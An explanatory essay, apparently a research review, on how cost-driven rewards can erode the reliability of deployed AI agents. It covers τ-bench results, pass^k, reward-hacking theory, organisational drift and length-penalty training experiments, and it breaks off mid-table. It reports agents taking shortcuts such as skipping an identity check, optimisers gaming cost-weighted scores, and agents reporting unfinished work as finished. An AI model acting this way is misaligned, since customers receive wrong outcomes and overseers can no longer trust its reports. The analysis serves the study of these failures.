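# Cost savings and reliability in deployed AI agents

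## Cost, reliability and reward in a deployed agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code execution or a customer database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork, and they pay for every run. Most tasks can be done in a cheaper or a more expensive way, and the cheaper way often fails more. Developers and operators also score their agents, and a score that includes the money saved but omits some of the failures will favour the cheaper way. It takes both theory and measurement to determine whether this makes agents less dependable and, if it does, whether the damage stays the same size or keeps growing.

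A customer asks an online shop's AI support agent to let her return a kettle she ordered six weeks ago. The agent can answer from memory, using what the model learned in training and what is already in the conversation. Shops commonly take goods back within 30 days, so it would say no. Or it can open the order record, which would show that the parcel only reached her last week. In this example, answering from memory is the *cheap method* and checking the record is the *careful method*. Both are ways to do the same task, but the cheap method costs less and fails more often.

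A model's memory is a poor guide for a deployed agent because organisations have internal knowledge that no model saw in training (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). Mistakes from relying on memory have reached customers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent almost exactly like this one in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 database tools. A second language model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the replies contain the facts the customer needed, so a courteous conversation that ends in the wrong refund fails.

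### What a run costs and where operators save

Model providers usually bill by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In the simulated shop, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $0.38 per task, and 95.9% of that paid for text the model read, mostly the policy and the tool descriptions. Each tool call adds a step, and the model must also read the result. Operators also have to consider delay. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, gave bank-support agents a library of 698 documents to search. GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but it used 1.7 times the tokens and took roughly nine times as long. Operators also pay for human review, such as the minutes an employee spends approving a refund before it goes out.

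To reduce costs, an operator can use a smaller model or lower the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. The operator can also have the agent make fewer checks, or set a spending cap that ends a run after a fixed number of tokens or dollars.

Some of these savings may not reduce reliability. GPT-5.2 gained no visible advantage from the ninefold difference in delay, so there was presumably waste to cut. Other savings do substantial harm, and it can be hard to tell in advance which ones will. Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions to see whether the agent was following rules at all. Someone trying to cut costs might do the same, since the policy is part of the text that makes up most of the bill. In the shop, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8%. In a companion set of airline tasks, where baggage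 and refund rules are harder to guess, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### Where a reward acts

*Reward* here means any score that decides which behaviour survives. It can act in three places.

In training, a developer runs the model on many tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score deducts something for each tool call, and answers from memory are right often enough, the model learns to answer without checking the order record. It then does the same at every company that uses it.

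A reward also influences the choice of model. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, two 2025 models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each solved 56% of the tasks, but o4-mini cost $11.36 in total and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $42.11. The rule "take the cheapest model that solves at least half" picks o4-mini, which is reasonable on those figures. A *router*, a component that decides which model handles a request, can apply such a rule thousands of times a day.

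The pressure on AI budgets in 2026 works largely through company targets. A support manager with a target for cost per conversation might lower the agent's reasoning effort, or instruct it to open the order record only for expensive goods.

Only training changes the model itself. A model choice or a company target changes which model runs and the instructions, tools and budget around it, and the operator can reverse either by restoring the old settings. A habit from training is harder to remove. A model that has learned to skip checks may keep skipping them even when the budget allows them. All three kinds of change make old test results much less useful. Pan and colleagues hold that an operator who changes a prompt, policy, model or tool must retest whatever the change affects, because evidence about the previous configuration may no longer be valid.

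### Four dimensions of reliability

The usual measure of an agent is its success rate, which leaves out a good deal. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw four dimensions from the way safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability, and measure them separately from accuracy.

*Consistency* means that an agent's behavior and cost stay the same across repeated runs. An agent is inconsistent if, given the same customer and policy, it approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. It is also inconsistent if it reaches the same answer each time but at very different costs.

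*Robustness* is stable performance when conditions change, such as when a tool times out, a date arrives in another format, or the customer writes "end my plan" where the test case had "cancel my subscription".

*Predictability* is how well an agent's own confidence predicts its failures. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task may be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator decide which refunds a person should review.

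Rabanser and colleagues define *safety* narrowly, as how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm follows. In one of their examples, which is relevant to cost, a caller volunteers a booking reference, so the agent skips the identity check and changes the booking. The caller was the account holder, and the task counts as a success. But the agent has taken a *shortcut*, a low-effort method that earns the reward while leaving out work the task needs, and the success rate does not show that the check was skipped.

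The team then ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant problems, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that passed an outside check for errors. They also reworded the instructions, changed the tools' formats and made tools fail at random. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability, which they compute as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

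The slope of the reliability score is not directly comparable with the slope of accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same group maintains, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because of how the score is calculated. Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This gives 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. Because weak models can already score this high, the reliability score has little room to rise.

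The separate measures are more informative than the average. Calibration has improved clearly in recent models, and rule-breaking has become rarer, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Most models handle failing tools well, but many still have trouble with reworded requests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so an operator who switches to a smaller model to save money won't necessarily lose reliability on every dimension. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning, but this comparison is between different models, so it can only suggest what happens when an operator turns down the reasoning effort on one of them.

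How much reliability a company needs from an agent depends on whether a person checks the agent's work before it reaches the customer. Rabanser and colleagues call the human reviewer a backstop. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own. A company that cuts review to save money therefore makes its service less dependable, even if the agent's test scores stay the same.

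### Two measures: pass^k and cost per success

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. It is stricter than the older pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts.

Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle case correctly in 90% of runs, and that the runs are independent. If eight customers have the same problem, the probability that all eight get the right answer is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

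This calculation works for a single task or for many tasks of equal difficulty, but not for an average over tasks of mixed difficulty. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs in the simulated shop, and 0.61⁸ is roughly 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of just under 25%. The measured figure is higher because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. For the same reason, two agents with 90% average success can differ greatly in reliability. If one always solves nine tasks in ten and never the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%, and the operator can send the tenth kind of task to a person. If the other succeeds nine times in ten on every task, its pass^8 is 43%, and the operator can't avoid the failures by sending one kind of task to a person.

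So pass^k has to be estimated from repeated runs. If c of n recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n.

Newer agents show the same gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. On the banking tasks of Shi and colleagues, the highest success rate for a single run was 25.5%, and no system solved more than 13.4% of tasks in all four attempts. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% in all three, but GPT-6 Astra's two rates were equal on another group.

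The second measure, called *cost per success* here, comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025). It is the average cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds, because an agent with success probability p needs on average 1/p independent attempts to get one success. By this measure, each solved airline task cost about 41 cents with o4-mini and about $1.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model made only one run, so the figures give no information about pass^k.

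A model with a low price per attempt can still have a high cost per success. Erol and colleagues estimated the cost of solving a set of competition mathematics problems, assuming that a human expert takes over wherever the expert is cheaper per correct answer. The expected cost per problem was $15.33 with the small Llama-3.1-8B model and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model.

In the refund case, however, cost per success can favor the less reliable method. Suppose an answer from memory costs 2 cents and is right 70% of the time, while a checked answer costs 6 cents and is right 95% of the time (the numbers are invented). Cost per success is then 2.9 cents for memory and 6.3 cents for checking. But the formula counts only the cost of another attempt when an answer is wrong. The customer with the kettle got one answer, which was wrong, and the formula omits the losses that follow from it.

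### One claim, three links

The claim that cost savings erode the reliability of agents is really a chain of three:

1. The reward favours the cheap method.
2. Reliability falls when agents use the cheap method more.
3. The fall keeps growing after the saving was made.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A reward may favour short runs, and the agent may shorten them by cutting only wasted steps, without becoming less reliable. Or reliability may fall, as it did when the airline agent ran without its policy, without any evidence that it would fall further the following month.

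A *one-off drop* is a fall in reliability that follows a saving and then stays the same size. *Erosion* is a fall that keeps growing. Suppose the refund agent goes from 95% to 90% correct when the company turns down its reasoning effort. If it is still at 90% a year later, that is a one-off drop. If it is at 90% after a month, 87% after six months and 82% after a year, with no further savings in between, that is erosion. Three savings in a row, each with its own one-off drop, can look like erosion because reliability also keeps falling.

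Reliability engineers have long studied reliability growth, the reverse of erosion. Pan and colleagues, who always define reliability over a stated period, examine how often self-driving test cars dropped out of autonomous mode per mile each month. They fit a line to the logarithm of that rate, and a downward slope means reliability is growing. In those terms, erosion is an upward slope in the failure rate, while a one-off drop in reliability is a single step up, after which the rate stays flat. One test before a saving and one after it will show a difference in either case, but they can't distinguish erosion from a one-off drop.

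## Why a reward can favour the cheaper method, and how the loss can grow

The expected cost of a task is the price of running the method plus the probability of failure times the loss per failure. The loss might be a refund paid twice, an hour of a supervisor's time or a customer who doesn't come back.

In an invented example, an agent can settle refund claims by two methods. The cheap method costs $0.20 per claim and succeeds in 92% of cases, while the careful method costs $1.00 and succeeds in 98%. Each failure loses $30. The expected cost of a claim is $0.20 + 0.08 × $30 = $2.60 with the cheap method and $1.00 + 0.02 × $30 = $1.60 with the careful one, so spending an extra $0.80 prevents $1.80 of losses on average. Cost per success favours the cheap method, at $0.22 against $1.02, because it leaves out those losses.

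### The counted share

Developers and operators can only reward what somebody has recorded. The *counted share* is the fraction of the losses from failures that is recorded and so enters the reward. If the counted share is a quarter, each failure adds $7.50 to the score instead of $30, and the cheaper method looks better.

| Counted share | Scored cost, cheap method | Scored cost, careful method | Method the reward favours |
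|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.20 | $1.00 | cheap |
| 25% | $0.80 | $1.15 | cheap |
| 50% | $1.40 | $1.30 | careful |
| 100% | $2.60 | $1.60 | careful |

The two scores are equal when the counted share equals the difference in price divided by the difference in expected losses, which here is $0.80 / $1.80, or about 44%. Below that share, an agent or manager who improves the score makes the real result worse. On 10,000 claims a month, switching to the cheap method would appear in the accounts as a saving of $3,500, while the true cost would rise by $10,000.

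The counted share of the loss can fall to a quarter without much negligence. This happens if staff hear about half of the failures and the department that set the target bears half of the loss from each one. Staff can miss failures because customers who accept a wrong refusal don't complain, and because agents sometimes report unfinished work as finished, as experiments described later show.

The share of losses that the reward includes can also differ between the two methods. An agent that opens the order record and finds it missing will probably tell the customer so, and the failure will be recorded. An agent that answers from memory gives a confident wrong answer, which may not be recorded as a failure. If the reward included every loss from the careful method, that method's score would be the full $1.60, and the reward would still favour the cheap method until it included 58% of the cheap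 method's losses.

If a failure costs less than $13.33 (the 80 cents divided by the six-point difference in failure rates), the cheap method is the better choice even with complete accounts. If a failure costs $300, counting about 4.4% of that cost is enough to choose the careful method. Large losses are also harder to overlook, but a rare one may not have happened yet when the operator compares the methods.

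### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents were deployed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Another example is a factory that pays by the piece. Its workers may make more pieces of lower quality or, if the factory inspects quality closely, make good pieces but neglect the machines.

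In their model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured output, and the worker divides effort between the tasks. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The bonus should therefore shrink as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable and as the two tasks compete more for the worker's attention. It can fall to zero or below even if the employer measures the first task perfectly.

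Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Suppose the owner can measure speed but not attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to put all their effort into speed, so a fixed fee is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people do some work willingly, so a builder on a fixed fee still works and is willing to divide the effort as the owner asks.

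In the refund case, the operator knows the token bill exactly but the correctness of refunds only roughly, so a reward for saving tokens draws effort away from checking. The analogy is loose, though, because effort is a burden to a worker but doesn't affect an agent's behaviour until somebody includes the token bill in the reward. The agent also has no exact counterpart to the builder's willingness to work. The closest is perhaps a habit of checking left over from earlier training, which a cost term in the reward could remove.

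The economic theory also suggests remedies other than a better score. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as substitutes for incentives where performance is hard to measure. An operator could block every refund decision until the agent has opened the order record. They also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. For an agent, that would mean using a separate checker whose reward does not depend on cost.

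### When a score is hackable

Computer scientists ask a related question in more formal terms: can a change that improves the score make the result worse? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect reward that a developer actually optimises. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

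J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The paper's example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy and lower the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which is worse for the owner. Leaving things out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, depending on whether the omitted items together can outweigh one that the reward includes.

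The refund example is hackable with a counted share of 25%, but not with a share of 50% and only two methods to choose from, because the careful method then has both the lower scored cost and the lower true cost.

That result no longer holds when the agent has more options. A third, very careful method could cost $3.00 a claim and fail in 0.5% of cases. Its true cost would be $3.15 and its scored cost, which counts half the losses, about $3.08. On both measures the careful method is still best, followed by the cheap one and then the very careful one. But the agent could also mix methods, using the very careful one for a random fifth of the claims and the careful one for the rest. This mixture has a true cost of $1.91 a claim, well below the cheap method's $2.60, but a scored cost of $1.66, above the cheap method's $1.40. An optimiser comparing the two by scored cost would therefore replace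 the mixture with the cheap method, raising the true cost.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policies include all random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all as equal. For a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that does neither. A company choosing between two fixed configurations is therefore safer than a developer whose training can adjust an agent's behaviour slightly.

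A reward can be hackable without being hacked, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. They call their definition arguably too strict because it treats unlikely reversals the same as likely ones. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues make the same criticism and propose a definition with a baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that definition: a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a deployed agent, the natural reference is the way it worked before the saving. By this definition, a refund agent that switches from the careful method to the cheap one because of its score has hacked the reward, while an agent that always used the cheap method has not, though it loses the same amount of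 money.

### A router and its users

The party that sets the reward is often not the one that suffers the failures. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, analyses this as a game between a provider and a user who pays a flat subscription fee. The provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. The provider moves first, deciding which model gets the task and how often to pass a task to the reasoning model after the standard model fails. Each attempt uses the provider's computing time and makes the user wait. After a failure, the user either tries again or gives up. If the user gives up, the provider incurs a penalty, which represents the revenue it expects to lose from cancelled subscriptions. Because the fee is flat, the only drawback of another attempt for the user is the delay. Trying again is worthwhile as long as the value of a finished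 task times the chance of success exceeds that delay.

Here is a case with invented numbers, all in the same unit of money.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost per attempt | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Chance of success | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| User's delay per attempt | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Expected attempts until success | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Provider's cost per success | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| User's delay per success | 0.25 | 0.19 |

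If a finished task is worth more than 0.25 to the user, the user will retry either model until it succeeds. Mahmood proves that the provider then does best with the model that has the lower cost per success. Here that is the standard model, although the user would finish sooner with the reasoning model. In this case the provider's and the user's interests agree only when the same model has both the lower cost and the lower delay per success.

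So far the user loses only time. The outcome is worse for a task worth just 0.20, because the standard model is no longer worth retrying, though the reasoning model still is. A user who gets only the standard model gives up after the first failure, which leaves 60% of tasks undone. The provider could keep the user by moving failed tasks to the reasoning model about 62% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.37. With these numbers, Mahmood's formula implies that this is worthwhile for the provider only if an abandoned task costs it more than 0.45.

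If neither model is worth retrying, the provider should use the reasoning model only when the penalty exceeds the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate, which is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The same rule applies in the refund example, where careful work is worth its extra cost once the counted loss per failure exceeds $13.33. The penalty for abandonment is the part of the user's trouble that costs the provider money.

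Mahmood also finds a case in which the provider gains by making its service slower. A provider that charges a fixed subscription price pays for every retry, so it may prefer users to give up if an abandoned task costs it little enough. In the example with a valuable task, serving a user until the task succeeds costs the provider 0.25. If the provider slowed the models enough that users quit after one failure, and each abandoned task cost it 0.20, its expected cost would be 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.22. Mahmood suggests that users can prevent this by cancelling readily or by choosing the model themselves, and that providers can offer guarantees.

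All these results assume that the user notices failures and then retries, complains or leaves. Mahmood points out that the provider needs no independent check of correctness, because it can infer a failure from a follow-up prompt or negative feedback. But a user who cannot recognise a wrong answer accepts it, and the session ends as it would after a correct one. If every user accepted the first answer, the provider would pay 0.10 with the standard model and 0.40 with the reasoning model. The reasoning model would then cost four times as much instead of twice as much, and no abandonment penalty would offset the difference, because no user would leave.

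Mahmood also assumes that every attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success. Agents often fail the same tasks repeatedly, as the pass^k results show, and retries then help less than they do in the game. The game is theoretical and uses no data on how providers route requests.

### From a single drop to a growing loss

Nothing described so far makes reliability keep falling. The refund agent's reliability drops once, from 98% to 92%, and stays there. Reliability erodes only if something keeps changing after the cost saving.

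Continued optimisation may make the loss grow. If the reward counts only a quarter of the cost of failure, each additional percentage point of failure adds 7.5 cents to the scored cost of a claim and 30 cents to the true cost. An optimiser will therefore accept any change that saves more than 7.5 cents per added point of failure. The switch to the cheap method saved about 13 cents per point. The optimiser would also accept a shorter set of instructions that saved 10 cents and added one point of failure, which would raise the true cost by another 20 cents.

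In this example, the cheap method costs only 20 cents, and a saving of 7.5 cents offsets each further point of failure. Even saving the full 20 cents would offset fewer than three points, so reliability cannot fall below about 89% as long as the share of failures that is counted stays the same. The limit disappears if the optimiser also finds ways to fail that nobody records, because that share then falls. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but the true reward then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Training experiments with penalties on length or tool calls have also produced such collapses.

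A model stops optimising when its training ends, but a router that updates its rules every night continues to optimise, as does a team that trims the prompt every month to meet a target. Any resulting loss of reliability is erosion if "the saving" means the reward, which the operator set once, or a series of one-off drops if each later change of method counts as a separate saving.

An operator also learns nothing new about a method it has stopped using. Suppose the price of the careful method falls from $1.00 to $0.40 a year after the switch. Even with only a quarter of the losses counted, the careful method would now cost 55 cents a claim, against 80 cents for the other method. But a router that relies on its own past runs still uses the old figure of $1.15, so it never tries the careful method again. The agent remains 92% reliable throughout, while the cost of the wrong choice rises from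 $1.00 a claim to $1.60.

Saving money on checks can have the same effect more directly, because companies also use checks to find failures. At a counted share of 50%, the refund agent's reward correctly favours the careful method. If the company then cuts its audits and the share drops to 25%, the reward favours the cheap method instead. The people who cut the audits will not see the resulting rise in failures without the audits to reveal it.

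### Hidden defects

Some failures do damage beyond the task itself. An agent can leave a wrong delivery date in an order record, a bug in a script or a false note in its own memory, and later runs rely on it. The number of such hidden defects follows a simple equation:

D(t+1) = (1 − r) × D(t) + n

Here D(t) is the number of hidden defects in month t, n is the number of new ones each month, and r is the fraction of existing ones that staff or automatic checks find and repair each month. The number of hidden defects settles at n / r, where repairs equal new defects.

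Suppose the agent leaves two defects a month, and monthly checks find and fix half of those present. The number of defects then settles at 2 / 0.5 = 4. The company switches to the cheaper method and reduces its checks, so the agent now leaves five defects a month and the checks find 20%. The number of defects rises gradually towards 5 / 0.2 = 25, reaching 8.2 after one month, 14.2 after three, 19.5 after six and 23.6 after a year. If each defect spoiled 0.2% of runs, failures from these defects would climb from 0.8% to nearly 5%, with no further saving.

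This is erosion as defined earlier, and it eventually stops. A company that tested the agent a month after the change would find a fifth of the eventual increase. One that tested after two years would find a stable agent and might conclude that the decline had never been gradual. Either change alone would have raised the level only to 10. The effects of cheaper work and weaker checking multiply, which is a reason not to introduce them together.

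The level rises without limit if nobody repairs anything, because the number of defects then grows by n every month. It can also rise without limit if defects produce new defects, for example when an agent copies a wrong date into three more records. If each existing defect produced 0.1 new ones a month, the level in the example would settle at 50 instead of 25. At 0.2 or more it would never settle, because defects would multiply at least as fast as the checks removed them.

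The operator can restore the old method and the old checks in a minute, but the records take months to clean, so reliability recovers slowly. The number of defects falls from 25 to 14.5 after one month, 9.3 after two and 6.6 after three.

### Pressure on the people around the agent

The repair rate r depends on how much time people have for checking. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why that time may keep shrinking. They draw on simulation models and more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. They treat the capability of a process as a stock that builds up slowly through time spent on improvement and maintenance. Without upkeep, it declines as machines wear and procedures go out of date.

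A manager who needs more output this week can get it by cancelling maintenance, because the machine doesn't have to stop. This also lowers the maintenance bill. Repenning and Sterman call the following months a "grace period", because capability hasn't yet declined and the decision looks like a success. Later the machine breaks down more often and output falls. The manager is now further behind, has even less time for maintenance, and cancels more of it. Repenning and Sterman call this vicious circle the capability trap. In their simulation, shifting effort from improvement to production raises performance at first but lowers it later, and the opposite shift does the reverse.

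The policy documents an AI model reads, the connections to its tools and the test cases that catch its mistakes all go out of date without regular work, even though the model itself does not wear out like a machine. A support team that stops reviewing transcripts to save money will probably notice nothing for some weeks. Once complaints arrive, the same people have to answer them, which leaves less time to find the cause. In the defect equation, the rise in D then lowers r, and the level climbs past 25.

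Repenning and Sterman describe a single process under pressure, while Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes organisations in which many people make such decisions separately. He pictures work as a space bounded by economic failure, an unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways of working that take less effort. Both pressures move work roughly towards the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations and tend to keep those that save money or effort, so practice shifts without anyone deciding to change it. Safety campaigns push back, but the pressures remain when a campaign ends.

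Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrügge in Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, its cargo, passenger numbers, harbour facilities, timetable and crew had each cut costs in sensible ways at different times. None of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up. Rasmussen interprets the court reports on Zeebrügge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as showing that cost pressure systematically pushed organisations towards accidents, rather than that independent errors happened to coincide.

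A company that runs an agent can get into the same position. Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, an automatic rule misses 20% of those errors, and a human reviewer misses 20% of the errors that get past the rule. Then 0.2% of refunds go out wrong. If one team lowers the agent's reasoning effort, another relaxes the rule, and a third gives reviewers half the time, each of the three error rates might double. Each team expects its own saving to double the final error rate to 0.4%, but together the changes raise it eightfold, to 1.6%.

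The defect equation predicts that the decline will level off, while Rasmussen's migration continues until something stops it. That may be an accident, because people often find out where the limit was only by crossing it. His evidence on this point is weaker than his examples suggest, because he works backwards from disasters, where drift is easy to find, rather than from a sample of firms under cost pressure, many of which presumably never came near a disaster. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the behaviour he described, which shows that his account is coherent but not how common drift is. Both theories also concern people, who adjust their habits every day. An agent with a fixed model and fixed instructions does not, so drift would have to come through retraining, through its stored notes and records, or through the people who change its settings.

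### Two replies

Savings can pay for better checks. Suppose the refund agent uses the cheap method, and a separate check at 30 cents a claim catches three quarters of its failures without false alarms. The agent then uses the careful method to redo the claims that were caught, which are 6% of the total. This arrangement costs 56 cents a claim to run, and about 2.1% of claims still fail. Including the losses from those failures, the true cost is roughly $1.20 a claim, compared with $1.60 for the careful method alone, which was hardly more reliable. Even the reward that includes only a quarter of the losses would favour this arrangement, because the cost it counts is 72 cents a claim, compared with 80 cents for the cheap method without a check.

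But the reply depends on the price of the check. If the check costs 40 cents, the arrangement still has the lowest true cost, about $1.30, but its scored cost rises to 82 cents, and the flawed reward would favour dropping the check to save 2 cents. The reply also depends on what the company does with the money it saves. In the successful programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often deliberately put the time and money freed by higher productivity into further improvement. These programmes were exceptions, and in many of the other firms, early gains led to staff cuts or higher targets, and capability stalled or declined.

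The other reply is that some careful methods are wasteful. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, model an agent's reliability as a curve with diminishing returns. If internal reasoning is held fixed and left out of the calculation, a step that outputs L tokens succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−βL), where β describes how quickly more tokens help. With β = 0.003, the probability is 95% at 1,000 tokens and 99.8% at 2,000, and another 1,000 tokens add only about a quarter of a point. With β = 0.0005, it is 39% at 1,000 tokens and 78% at 3,000.

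A workflow succeeds only if all its steps do, so their probabilities of success multiply. With 3,000 tokens for the easy step and 1,000 for the hard one, the workflow succeeds 39% of the time. Swapping the amounts raises this to 74% for the same bill. Yang and Zhu show that under the best allocation, an additional token would raise the logarithm of reliability by the same amount in every step that receives tokens. An operator who cut the easy step from 3,000 tokens to 1,000 and left the hard step at 1,000 would halve the bill and lower the workflow's success rate by about two percentage points.

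The curve is an assumption that Yang and Zhu chose for convenience, and they illustrate it with made-up parameters. Still, if real agents behave at all like this, many savings will barely reduce reliability. Cutting 2,000 tokens from the easy step lowers the bill by the same amount as cutting 2,000 from the hard one, so the operator can find out which tokens were unnecessary only from a record of failures.

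## Training experiments that penalise long reasoning and tool calls

The theory assumes that penalising a model for effort makes it work less carefully, and several research teams have tested this in training. They add a *length penalty*, which lowers the reward for longer outputs, or a similar penalty for tool calls, and measure accuracy as training goes on. In some runs the model became much cheaper to run and stayed as accurate as before. In others accuracy held steady for hundreds of steps and then fell by more than 20 points.

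### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares a model's answers with one another. Each step runs as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually 16.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong, and adds any term for length.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
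4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula, which also limits how far one training step can change the model and penalises it for drifting from its starting point.

If two of four answers are right, the average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A tiny length penalty hardly changes these figures, because nearly all of the spread in scores comes from the difference between right and wrong answers.

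If all four answers are wrong, only length separates them. The table shows such a group under two penalties, one ten times the other.

| Tokens in the answer | Score at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | Score at 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.02 | −0.2 | +1.34 |
| 3,000 | −0.03 | −0.3 | +0.45 |
| 4,000 | −0.04 | −0.4 | −0.45 |
| 5,000 | −0.05 | −0.5 | −1.34 |

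When all four answers are wrong, their scores differ only by the penalty, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight. Even under the smaller penalty, training reinforces the shortest wrong answer more strongly than it reinforced a right answer in the mixed group. With no penalty, all four answers would score zero and the group would not change the model.

All-wrong groups are common only on hard questions. In groups of 16 answers, about 2.8% are all wrong when the model solves the question 20% of the time, and 44% are when it solves the question 5% of the time. On an easy question that the model solves 95% of the time, 44% of groups contain only right answers. In those groups, a bonus for short right answers determines every advantage, however small the bonus is.

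### A collapse after 600 steps

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 15,000 mathematics problems under 11 rewards. Each run lasted 1,200 steps, with a test every 200 steps on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of these problems, using 5,553 tokens on average.

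Five of the runs differed only in how length affected the score of a wrong answer, apart from one repeat with a different random start. Leaving out a fixed reward for correct formatting, the score was

c + 0.3 × c × (1 − ℓ/L) − β × (1 − c) × (1 − ℓ/L).

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L is the maximum allowed, 8,192. A right answer earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. The weight β set the size of the length term for wrong answers. Each cell below gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens.

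| Step | β = 0, run A | β = 0, run B | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
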